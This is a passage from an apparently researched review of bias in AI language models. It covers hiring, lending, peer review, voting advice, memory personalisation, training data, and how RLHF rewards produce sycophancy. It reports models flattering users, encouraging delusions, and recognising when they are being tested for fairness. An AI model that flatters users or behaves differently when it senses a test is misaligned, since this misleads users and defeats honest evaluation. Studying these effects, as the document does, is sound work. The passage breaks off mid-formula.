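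Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found little bias in current models. They gave 12 CVs, each under 40 different names, to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated each candidate from 1 to 5, decided whether to shortlist them, and ranked candidates in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the test with loan applications and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates on average, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White names, a difference well within chance.

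The order in which candidates were listed made at least as much difference as their names. In the ranking test, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore give some of them a small advantage unrelated to merit or race.

### Realistic hiring details

The tests by Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that such tests can miss a bias that appears under more realistic conditions. In their first, simple test, a model acted as a recruiter and read CVs that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or gender. The instructions included one of four warnings against bias, and the interview rates were almost equal.

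Then they added the company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They kept the warnings against bias, but interview rates now differed by up to 12%. The gap always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Mistral Small, a publicly downloadable model, went from a 2% gap to an 11% gap in favour of Black candidates.

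Karvonen and Marks got gaps of about the same size after removing every phrase in the company material that praised diversity, an obvious possible cause. The text from Meta, one of the employers, had praised "people from all backgrounds". Their results don't explain why the extra details matter, and the effect is hard to predict. With Meta's description and a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9%. Asking for a short explanation before the decision removed the gap, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back.

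Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's written reasoning, which contained only ordinary remarks about skills and experience. To detect the bias, an employer would have had to compare the decisions on each pair of CVs.

Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers took the names out and added membership of a college alumni group, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may differ in prestige and other ways, so race isn't the only possible reason.

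The reassuring results from 2026 may therefore not hold in realistic conditions. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, but without a company description or an instruction to be highly selective. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias in a similar setting. The small lean that remained in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings, 0.047 points on the five-point scale, also favoured Black candidates. It may be chance, and it nearly disappeared when two of the models reasoned before answering. Someone would have to repeat the realistic test on the newest models to find out whether they have lost the bias or only pass the simple test.

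Even the realistic version differed from real recruitment. One of the two sets of CVs came entirely from information technology, and most tests lacked the detailed job description that a recruiter would normally compare each CV with.

### Lending

The evidence on lending is more limited. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with mortgage applications, in which GPT models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for White applicants with identical finances.

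Newer studies don't show this pattern. In Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, the models rated loan applications with Black names 0.045 points higher on the five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction, and the models approved both groups at similar rates. Morla and colleagues asked for an interest-rate band as well as an approval, and found a consistent order among groups only in hiring.

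This is weak evidence that the mortgage bias has gone. The newer studies used general credit applications and different models, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not ask for an interest rate. A lender can approve two applicants and still charge one of them a higher rate, so a test of approvals alone would miss part of what the earlier experiment found.

### Peer review

When researchers submit a paper to a journal, an editor decides whether to send it to reviewers, who judge its quality. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play both roles for ten papers from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a leading journal. They gave each paper a single invented author, with one of 40 names and one of four universities. The universities were Harvard, Stanford, and two less prestigious public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. The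 experiment produced 402,500 responses.

The university mattered more than the name. Papers from the less prestigious universities got quality scores about 1% lower from the "editor" and 0.6% lower from the "reviewer". The reviewer also recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with 6.7% overall, though that result is statistically fragile. The average effects of gender and race were 0.3% or less on every measure.

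Gender had a clearer effect in combination with prestige. The gap between women and men in rejection recommendations was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at less prestigious universities than at famous ones, and this difference remained significant after correction.

A 1% penalty is less than one point on a score of 80, so it would rarely change the outcome for a strong paper. But all ten papers had already passed a demanding review, and Howell and colleagues expect status to matter more for borderline submissions, where a small difference can change the decision. They collected their data from one model between December 2024 and February 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

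A university's reputation can't justify the penalty, because the text being scored is the same. A famous university can be a sign of good research, but that might only justify a reader with little time in opening one paper before another. Howell and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini could correctly name who wrote six of the ten papers after the names had been removed, so they had to alter the titles and abstracts as well.

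### Choosing references

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) applied the method to literature searches. For each of 660 articles from 22 fields, the study gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku the title and abstract, along with 20 to 48 of the works the article cited. It kept the cited works' titles and abstracts but replaced their authors with invented ones, either all men or all women. The models then chose the most relevant works, usually ten. Every work appeared under both men's and women's names, so the study could compare how often the models chose it in each case.

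The measure is

$$\text{NSD} = \frac{p_m - p_f}{p_m + p_f},$$

where $p_m$ is how often the model selected a work when it appeared under men's names, as a share of those appearances, and $p_f$ is the same share for women's names. Zero means equal treatment and 1 means that the model chose only men.

He first compared a few men on a mostly female list with a few women on a mostly male one. For GPT-4o the value was 0.042, so it chose the works about 9% more often when they had men's names. The gap was about 11% in the natural sciences and 5% in the social sciences. The Claude models mainly favoured whichever gender was the majority on the list. An instruction not to prefer men or the majority made little difference.

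No model showed a significant preference on lists with equal numbers of men and women. A model that simply preferred male authors should choose more men there too, so the bias seems to depend on the make-up of the list, perhaps because a few names of one gender stand out among many of the other. He considers perfectly balanced lists rare in practice, as they are in most fields, so balance will rarely protect users from the bias.

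### Why the directions conflict

The hiring studies illustrate how far the results can diverge:

| Study | Models | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | OpenAI, 2023 | White candidates favoured | Men favoured |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | OpenAI, 2024 | Black candidates slightly favoured | Women favoured or no gap |
| Karvonen and Marks, simple test | Several, up to 2025 | Almost no gap | Almost no gap |
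| Karvonen and Marks, realistic test | Several, up to 2025 | Black candidates favoured | Women favoured |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five, 2026 | No reliable gap | No reliable gap |

The age of the model explains part of this. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* proposes that early models reproduced the preference for White candidates in their training text, that post-training then pushed later models too far the other way, and that companies have since improved their post-training. The models' release dates fit this explanation but can't prove it, since companies changed much else about their models in those years.

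The peer review results are consistent with this too. Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training has reduced or reversed racial and gender biases but has not targeted bias based on institutional prestige. If so, biases that companies don't look for should last longer. The effects of homelessness and income in some of the medical studies may be another example of such biases.

But age can't be the whole explanation, because studies of the same model have found opposite biases. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes JobFair, a test in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction, whereas in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. The materials and wording must also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that gendered language in job descriptions may affect the direction of the bias.

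Stating a person's race can also have a different effect from implying it. Wang and colleagues cite a study of applications for medical training posts, in which GPT-4 favoured Black and Hispanic candidates in several specialties when the CV stated their race. The bias was much weaker when only a surname suggested their race.

Another possible cause is the form of the answer. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and found none. However, their experiment allowed ties, and the earlier result may have depended on forcing a strict order, so the format could still matter in other settings.

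Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names that suggested different races, and later asked what the request was for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equal every time, but they did exactly the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. Identical applications should tie anyway, so the result can't show whether the models were hiding a preference.

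Some published differences may be mistakes. In one side test, Vohra and Ravikiran seemed to find that a new wording made models rate candidates with Black names 0.32 points lower. They then discovered that their method of assigning names had given those candidates weaker applications. When both groups had the same applications, the gap almost vanished. Paired cases are meant to prevent this error, but testing only some of the pairs can easily reintroduce it.

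### More than one detail at a time

Changing a name rarely changes only one detail. Morla and colleagues checked the names in their experiment and found that the social class models inferred from a name closely followed the race they inferred. If a model favors Greg over Jamal, the cause may be inferred race, inferred class, or how familiar the name is.

Wang and colleagues' invented profiles suggest how much a model can infer from a name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 38% of people with White-sounding names upper-class, but only 14% of people with Black-sounding names. Names also signal age. The same model made 26% of people with names typical of the baby boom generation conservative, compared with 0% to 8% of people with names typical of younger generations. All four models in the study also made most people with White-sounding names Jewish, an association that few people designing a test of race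 would intend.

Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name but doesn't remove associations the names share, such as class. A bias linked to class still harms people with those names, so the result can be just as unfair. The cause matters more to someone trying to correct the bias, because training a model to ignore race might not change its reaction to class.

Most of these tests also use American names and groups. In India, caste can matter more, and the evidence there is mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* cites one study in which models shortlisted candidates from dominant castes more often, and another in which changing names in interview transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region had no significant effect.

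### One decision and a whole process

An experiment usually measures one decision, but a job applicant may face several in a row. Suppose a company uses a model to filter CVs, score written answers and assess video transcripts, and each stage passes 30% of White-named candidates and 25% of Black-named ones, as in the invented example. About 2.7% of the White-named candidates would pass all three stages, compared with 1.6% of the Black-named ones. The ratio between the two rates would be 0.83 at each stage, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but 0.58 for the whole process, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

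A later stage may also correct an earlier one, or the stages may be biased in different directions. A recruiter may overrule the model, although people don't always do so when its advice is biased. Morla and colleagues designed their cases with AI agents in mind, but each test was a single request, even the one in which the model played two people debating the decision. Such experiments can show that a detail affects a model's judgement, but the size of the effect in a real organisation still has to be measured there.

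### When nobody states an identity

A paired-case experiment needs a personal detail to change, so it can't test requests that leave a person's identity open. In responses to those requests, the bias lies in which people the model invents. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* compared patients invented by GPT-4 with real ones. Men made up 90% of 1,000 invented heart failure cases but only about half of real patients. For high blood pressure, the shares were 88% and about 49%. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the 15 heart and circulatory conditions studied. The newer GPT-4o over-represented men in 11 and women in the other four.

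Such a test uses the real population as its reference point, rather than equal treatment. No patient receives worse treatment in it, so the harm is less direct. A medical student who learned from these cases would rarely see a woman with heart failure, and might be slower to recognise the condition in women later.

The two kinds of test can produce different results. In the peer-review experiment, an author's gender had very little effect on average. Howell and colleagues then asked a related OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write CVs for the same invented academics. It gave a permanent post to 55% of the men and 31% of the women. Among full-time teaching staff at American universities, the real figures are 54% and 41%, so the model exaggerated an existing gap. A model that gives a woman's paper nearly the same score as a man's may still describe her career as less successful when it has to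 invent the details.

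## Tests of chatbots as people actually use them

Many of the studies described so far tested models through an API, without the system prompt, web search and memory that a chatbot adds. Any of these can change an answer. If a voter in Ohio asks a chatbot which Senate candidate to choose, the system prompt may include an instruction not to endorse anyone, a web search may return this week's news about the candidates, and the chatbot's memory may include an earlier conversation about the voter's job at a car factory.

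Outsiders can see little of this. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, notes that ChatGPT doesn't show logged-out users which model wrote an answer. Most evaluations of health advice use the API, and according to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), little testing has been done on whether the chatbots would answer differently.

### The same questions by API and in the chatbot

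Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both by API and through the companies' websites, and repeated each prompt five times. They submitted the API and website prompts within seconds of each other, used a new browser session for each trial, and switched off memory and chat history. They also switched off web search, except in Gemini, which they could only ask not to use it. Any remaining difference had to come from another part of the product or from a slightly different model behind the website, which outsiders can't rule out.

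Most of the nine tests covered general knowledge and reasoning. On average, the API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the chatbots'. They were also more consistent. Two runs of the same question agreed 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chatbots.

One test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. The two ChatGPT versions changed places on it:

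| System | Correct by API | Correct in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

These gaps are small for a test of 200 questions, so chance may explain some of them. The gaps in sycophancy were much larger. The researchers measured it with pairs of posts about personal disputes, in which the second post reversed who was in the wrong. A sycophantic model takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 percentage points more often in the chatbot than through the API, and the faster version of Gemini 3 Flash 19 points more often.

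The hidden system prompt is an obvious possible cause of the difference. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of these prompts to their API requests for five of the systems. This made the API answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots' answers, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are higher than 3.4 because they ignore direction, so opposite gaps don't cancel out.) The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, but the result suggests that adding a system prompt isn't enough to make an API test match a test of the product.

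Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that results from the API and ChatGPT can also differ in opposite directions for two models from the same company. They used an AI to play a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions, and ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Two research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT. When the researchers retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed, although its name was the same.

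No fixed correction could therefore convert API results into results for chatbots. Neither study measured political lean, so it is unclear how far the API findings on politics apply to the chatbots. Those findings are still good evidence about the models, but rankings of closely matched models are the least likely to hold. Researchers keep using APIs partly for practical reasons. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 requests every three hours, and some companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their websites.

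### The Dutch regulator's test of voting advice

Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) tested the voting advice of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It compared the chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting aids. These ask voters about 30 issues and show which parties' positions are closest to their answers.

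According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, the authority made 200 profiles of typical voters for each party in parliament and asked the chatbots for voting advice based on them. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 profiles in total, which would be only 100 for each of the 15 parties that won seats in 2023, and says the chatbots had to name the three best matches.

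The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that when chatbots matched voter profiles to parties, either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, which the press release doesn't name, the figure was over 80%. With the same number of profiles for every party, a chatbot that matched voters correctly would put each party first in about one in 15 cases, so these two together would come first in about 13%.

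Four parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly. They were BBB, a farmers' party; the Christian democratic CDA; the orthodox Protestant SGP; and DENK, which draws much of its support from voters with a migrant background. The liberal D66, which went on to win the election, came first much less often than the two favourites.

The chatbots mainly exaggerated the extremes at the expense of the centre and the smaller parties. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. This bias would barely show in a left–right score because the leans to the right and left nearly cancel.

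Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick the party that seems a safe choice for a voter's side of politics, and may fail to tell similar parties apart. Forecasts had the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA winning the most seats, which fits this explanation. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with much less media coverage, surprisingly often, so prominence can't be the whole cause.

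Using the voting aids as the standard is open to objection because their makers choose which issues to include, but their methods are public, so critics can check them. The result for the CDA doesn't depend on that standard. A chatbot that recommends another party for a profile containing the CDA's own positions has failed at the task.

The 56% figure does not estimate what chatbots told Dutch voters, because real voters aren't spread evenly across parties and few would give a chatbot a complete list of their views. *AI knows who you should vote for* (Vels, 2025) describes a more casual test that September, which had a different result. In it, 47 employees of a Dutch radio station asked four chatbots one question about voting. ChatGPT mostly named D66, and Gemini's answers varied, partly with the employee's chat history.

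In a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens, de León, Votta and colleagues found that only 10% thought they were likely to ask a chatbot for advice about candidates, parties or election issues. Among people aged 18 to 34, the share was 17%.

### Responses and later tests

The authority called on companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, and van der Burgt pointed out that the chatbots already refuse to help with improvised weapons. In March 2026, the Dutch interior minister told parliament that the findings had helped prompt talks with chatbot companies about their responsibilities. In written answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the minister mentioned no commitments from the companies and acknowledged that no Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids that give unreliable information.

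Later tests in other countries also found that chatbots favoured some parties. Danish researchers tested several leading chatbots in February and March 2026 and advised treating the answers with caution, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) compared a language model's voting advice in Germany with a standard formula that matches voters to parties on policy and gives more weight to the issues each voter cares about most. The model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did. The model hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two smaller parties with left-wing economic policies.

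Yet Atkinson and Saproza also found that following the model's advice would have brought most of the voters in their data to a party closer to their own views. Both findings can be true because the first compares the model's advice with the formula's best available match, while the second compares it with how people actually voted. Many people vote for a party that doesn't match their policy views very well, so even biased advice can bring them closer. The Dutch authority's comparison supports choosing a voting aid over a chatbot, but it can't show whether a chatbot is worse than no advice.

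Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people using a voting aid often click at random when they don't understand a statement, whereas a chatbot can explain it. Zhu thinks voters should ask chatbots about the parties, but not which one to choose.

In the United States, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so more than half of all the answers must have failed only on bias or sources, where the verdict depends more on the grader's judgement.

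### Princeton's audit of real accounts

When Gemini gave the Dutch radio employees different answers, their chat histories were one possible reason. Chance was another, and asking each chatbot once can't separate the two. A team at Princeton designed an audit that could. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.
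2. Participants told the researchers about their party, ideology and voting intention. The researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.
3. A browser extension sent a set of political questions through each participant's own account. It asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off.
4. Participants read the answers and could hide any part of them before sharing them.
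5. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw all four answers together in random order and didn't know which ones had used memory.

The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. One was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" In another, the participant named the issue they cared about most and then asked whom to vote for.

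The repeated answers make it possible to separate the effect of memory from chance. Two answers without memory differ only by chance, so the researchers can subtract that difference. Call the ratings of the answers with memory $P_1$ and $P_2$, and those without memory $T_1$ and $T_2$. For one user and one question, the extra difference is

$$E = \frac{|P_1-T_1|+|P_1-T_2|+|P_2-T_1|+|P_2-T_2|}{4} - |T_1-T_2|.$$

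Suppose a chatbot's answers to a Democrat score 0 and −1 without memory, and −2 and −3 with it. Comparing each answer without memory to each answer with it gives differences of 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. The two answers without memory differ by 1, so only 1 point of the average difference is more than chance would produce.

This calculation doesn't give the direction of the change, but comparing the averages does. In this invented case, the average is −0.5 without memory and −2.5 with it, so memory moved the answers 2 points towards the user's own party.

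The real changes were much smaller. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory also moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly as much as if one answer in 12 had moved by a full point and the rest had stayed the same.

Chance alone would produce an extra difference this large less than once in 1,000 times. The evidence for the direction is weaker, because the significance threshold was one in 20. The effect looks much smaller than in API tests where users announced their party, though those tests used different scales.

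Individual answers can change a lot even when the average change is small. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked about the Senate race, the answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio worried about the price of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it.

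The judges found outright recommendations like the one in Michigan in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, or about 0.3%. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time if memory made no difference. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the same week that chatbots were recommending candidates. The Princeton data suggest that such recommendations are rare, at least in ChatGPT. The lean came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and memory made no substantial difference to their tone or sources.

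The researchers call the analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The participants were willing to install an extension that sent questions through their accounts, so they may not be typical users. ChatGPT can often still see a user's full name and approximate location when memory is off. If it adapts its answers to those details, the audit would miss that personalisation, because it occurs whether memory is on or off. The two AI judges may also miss the same things.

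The audit is still better evidence about personalisation than most tests with invented users, because the memories came from real conversations. Its main limit is that it covers only one chatbot in the last four days of one campaign. It is also uncertain how many people such an effect could reach. In surveys cited by the Princeton team, between 8% and 40% of American adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked.

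### The sources chatbots cite

A chatbot that searches the web also chooses which sites to rely on. Researchers can measure bias in this choice by collecting the links from many answers, classifying each site and counting how often each type appears. *Challenges of Auditing* notes that studies have found that ChatGPT and OpenAI's API select different sources, so researchers need to collect the links from the product itself.

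A count of links also needs a reference point. If 10% of a chatbot's links on a topic lead to partisan sites, the chatbot may favour those sites, or they may simply publish 10% of what is available. One solution is to run the same searches on an ordinary search engine. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, did this for media that are controlled by foreign governments or support them. AI answers mostly cited these sites about as often as search engines linked to them.

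The chatbots also failed less often than the search engines, even though the test was more lenient towards search engines. An AI answer could fail by repeating a false story as true or by not challenging a false premise in the question. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave nothing but false information.

State media are only one kind of partisan source, so the result may not apply to American sites that support a party. A chatbot can also cite a site without adopting its views, as the Brookings result for Truth Social's chatbot illustrates. An answer may link to a party's website just to document what the party promises, so researchers studying sources have to check what the chatbot took from each page. Even when a chatbot uses sources neutrally, its users can end up worse informed than they would be from a page of search results if they don't notice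 which outlet the summary came from.

### Incidents after a change of system prompt

Planned tests can miss a sudden change because a company can rewrite a system prompt between tests, and users sometimes notice first. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

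Outsiders can only guess at the cause of most odd chatbot answers, but in the Grok case the company identified the change responsible, and the behaviour started and stopped with it. Although Wang and colleagues found that system prompts explained little of the average accuracy gap between APIs and chatbots, the Grok case shows that a single instruction can override a model's normal political answers.

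It can't show how often this happens. People noticed because the replies were public and unrelated to the posts they answered, but an instruction to describe one party's tax plans slightly more warmly could easily go unreported.

The number of people affected is often unknown. In February 2026, Dutch media reported that AI voting aids for local elections were giving false information and recommending parties that weren't standing. One of them, keus.nl, was built on Claude, and its maker took it offline. When a member of parliament asked how many people had used these sites, the minister had no figures.

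Repeating the same test over time can show whether an incident is part of a wider change. Brookings concluded from its tests of seven chatbots that only Grok's politics had shifted noticeably as political control changed in Washington. But tests months apart would have missed the May 2025 episode, which ended within days.

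## Where the biases come from and what reduces them

A company can easily reverse a change to a system prompt, as xAI did with Grok's, but training is much harder to undo. A large model learns from trillions of words, and retraining it on altered text would cost too much. To study where biases come from, researchers instead train a small model on extra text or compare copies of one model saved at different stages of training. Comparing different finished models gives weaker evidence because they differ in many ways at once.

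### Political text in the training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the text behind three models whose training data is public. About 5% of the pre-training documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. The post-training data contained less political text, but left-leaning documents were 4.5 to 6.3 times as common there. The AI classifiers used to label the documents missed left-leaning ones more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

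The researchers then compared the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions in their training documents. The average correlation was 0.88. One model, Olmo 3, leaned the same way before and after post-training, and its correlation with its training data rose only from about 0.91 to between 0.93 and 0.96.

Post-training could still have a large effect, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. If post-training doubled the strength of every position, the correlation would stay the same. Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 results also suggest that post-training matters, since the models they tested that had learned only from internet text were closest to people with moderate or conservative views, though they used different models and questions from Ceron's team. Ceron's team also acknowledge that a correlation can't show that different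 text would have produced different answers.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this by changing the text. They took Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on one of three kinds of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the Chinese government
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
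- a random sample of other web pages

All the copies then went through the same kind of English post-training. The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other documents had a weaker effect in the same direction. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, the answer from the copy trained on unscripted news was that it is a hybrid, and the answer from the copy trained on scripted news was no.

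This is good causal evidence, because the matched news covered similar events and still had less effect. The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models, since 6,400 articles would probably matter less to a model already trained on a lot of Chinese text. But commercial models are probably trained on far more than 6,400. Waight's team found long passages from state-coordinated news in 3.1 million documents in an open Chinese training set, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the 3.1 million came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material. State media's share of the data is much higher in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that it is as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

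### The same question in different languages

If training text biases a model's answers, those answers should vary by language, because the model learned each language from different documents. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose languages have few speakers elsewhere, commercial models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The team repeated both comparisons on newer models and got the same results.

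A much broader test suggests a more complicated pattern. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two groups. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and model for 12%.

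Those shares leave out the 88% of total variation that came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so changing the wording usually mattered more than changing the language. No language was consistently more conservative than another, and the pattern across languages matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance. The models resembled one another, possibly because they learned from similar text. But they also received the same translated prompts, so a quirk in a translation could have shifted all their answers in the same direction.

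The effect of language is also hard to separate from that of the company behind a model. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects a model's training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* adds that Chinese models may differ from others because of their training text as well as government regulation, although the government also influences that text.

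### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, published by Cambridge University Press, tried to separate the two sources of bias in OpenAI's older models. They attributed differences between languages to the training text, and differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to OpenAI's "filtering", by which they mainly meant post-training. Each model completed the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each language. Coders counted how many completions supported abortion rights:

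| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 29% | 43% |
| Polish | 22% | 32% |
| English | 26% | 90% |

Both models were more liberal in Swedish than in Polish, as public opinion in the two countries would suggest. Both also opposed Catalan independence more often in Spanish than in Catalan. These gaps support the idea that training text matters, but the evidence covers only a few languages, chosen because their speakers were known to disagree.

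The conclusion about filtering is weaker. GPT-4 was also a larger model with more recent training text, so post-training isn't the only possible explanation for the jump in English. The coding also affects the result, because neutral completions counted as not liberal. One neutral completion was that such a woman is "more than twice as likely to visit a doctor".

In a second task, the models labelled American politicians' tweets as left-wing or right-wing. GPT-4 gave fewer left-wing labels than GPT-3.5, which Walker and Timoneda interpret as less liberal output. But a conservative reader might see more tweets as left-wing, so fewer left-wing labels could instead indicate more liberal output.

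They recommend that companies choose training text carefully and avoid correcting bias afterwards. The Olmo 3 results support their concern about the text, and the comparison is cleaner because it is between stages of one model. Newer experiments give less support to their advice against later corrections, because some kinds of post-training have reduced bias considerably.

### Reward models trained on facts

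During post-training, many companies use a reward model, which scores answers by how much it predicts people would like them. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives left-wing answers higher scores, the chatbot may learn to write more of them.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average. The politics of the people whose ratings trained these models might explain this, so the researchers trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They used three model sizes and four datasets, including school science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the small amount of political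 content they found. The new models still favoured the left-wing statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

A greater share of true statements on the left could explain the factual reward models' preference on climate change, but the models leaned furthest left on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. They leaned right on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay's team also checked whether false and right-wing statements shared patterns of wording, such as more negatives, and found little sign of this except in the one set written by AI. The models may have picked up the association in pre-training, but the cause remains unknown. The team didn't train chatbots with these reward models, so the effect on chatbots' answers could be smaller.

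### How ratings produce sycophancy

Human ratings can also teach a model to agree with whoever is asking. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training:

1. A user states a false belief. Some of the model's possible answers agree with it, and others correct it.
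2. Raters compare pairs of answers. They choose the agreeable one slightly more often, perhaps because it seems kinder or because they share the belief.
3. The reward model learns to predict these choices, so it gives agreement a higher score.
4. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including the agreeable ones.

In a common version of step 3, the scores $r_A$ for agreeing and $r_C$ for correcting satisfy

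$$P(\text{raters prefer agreement}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_C)}}.$$

In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, step 4 changes the odds of agreement to

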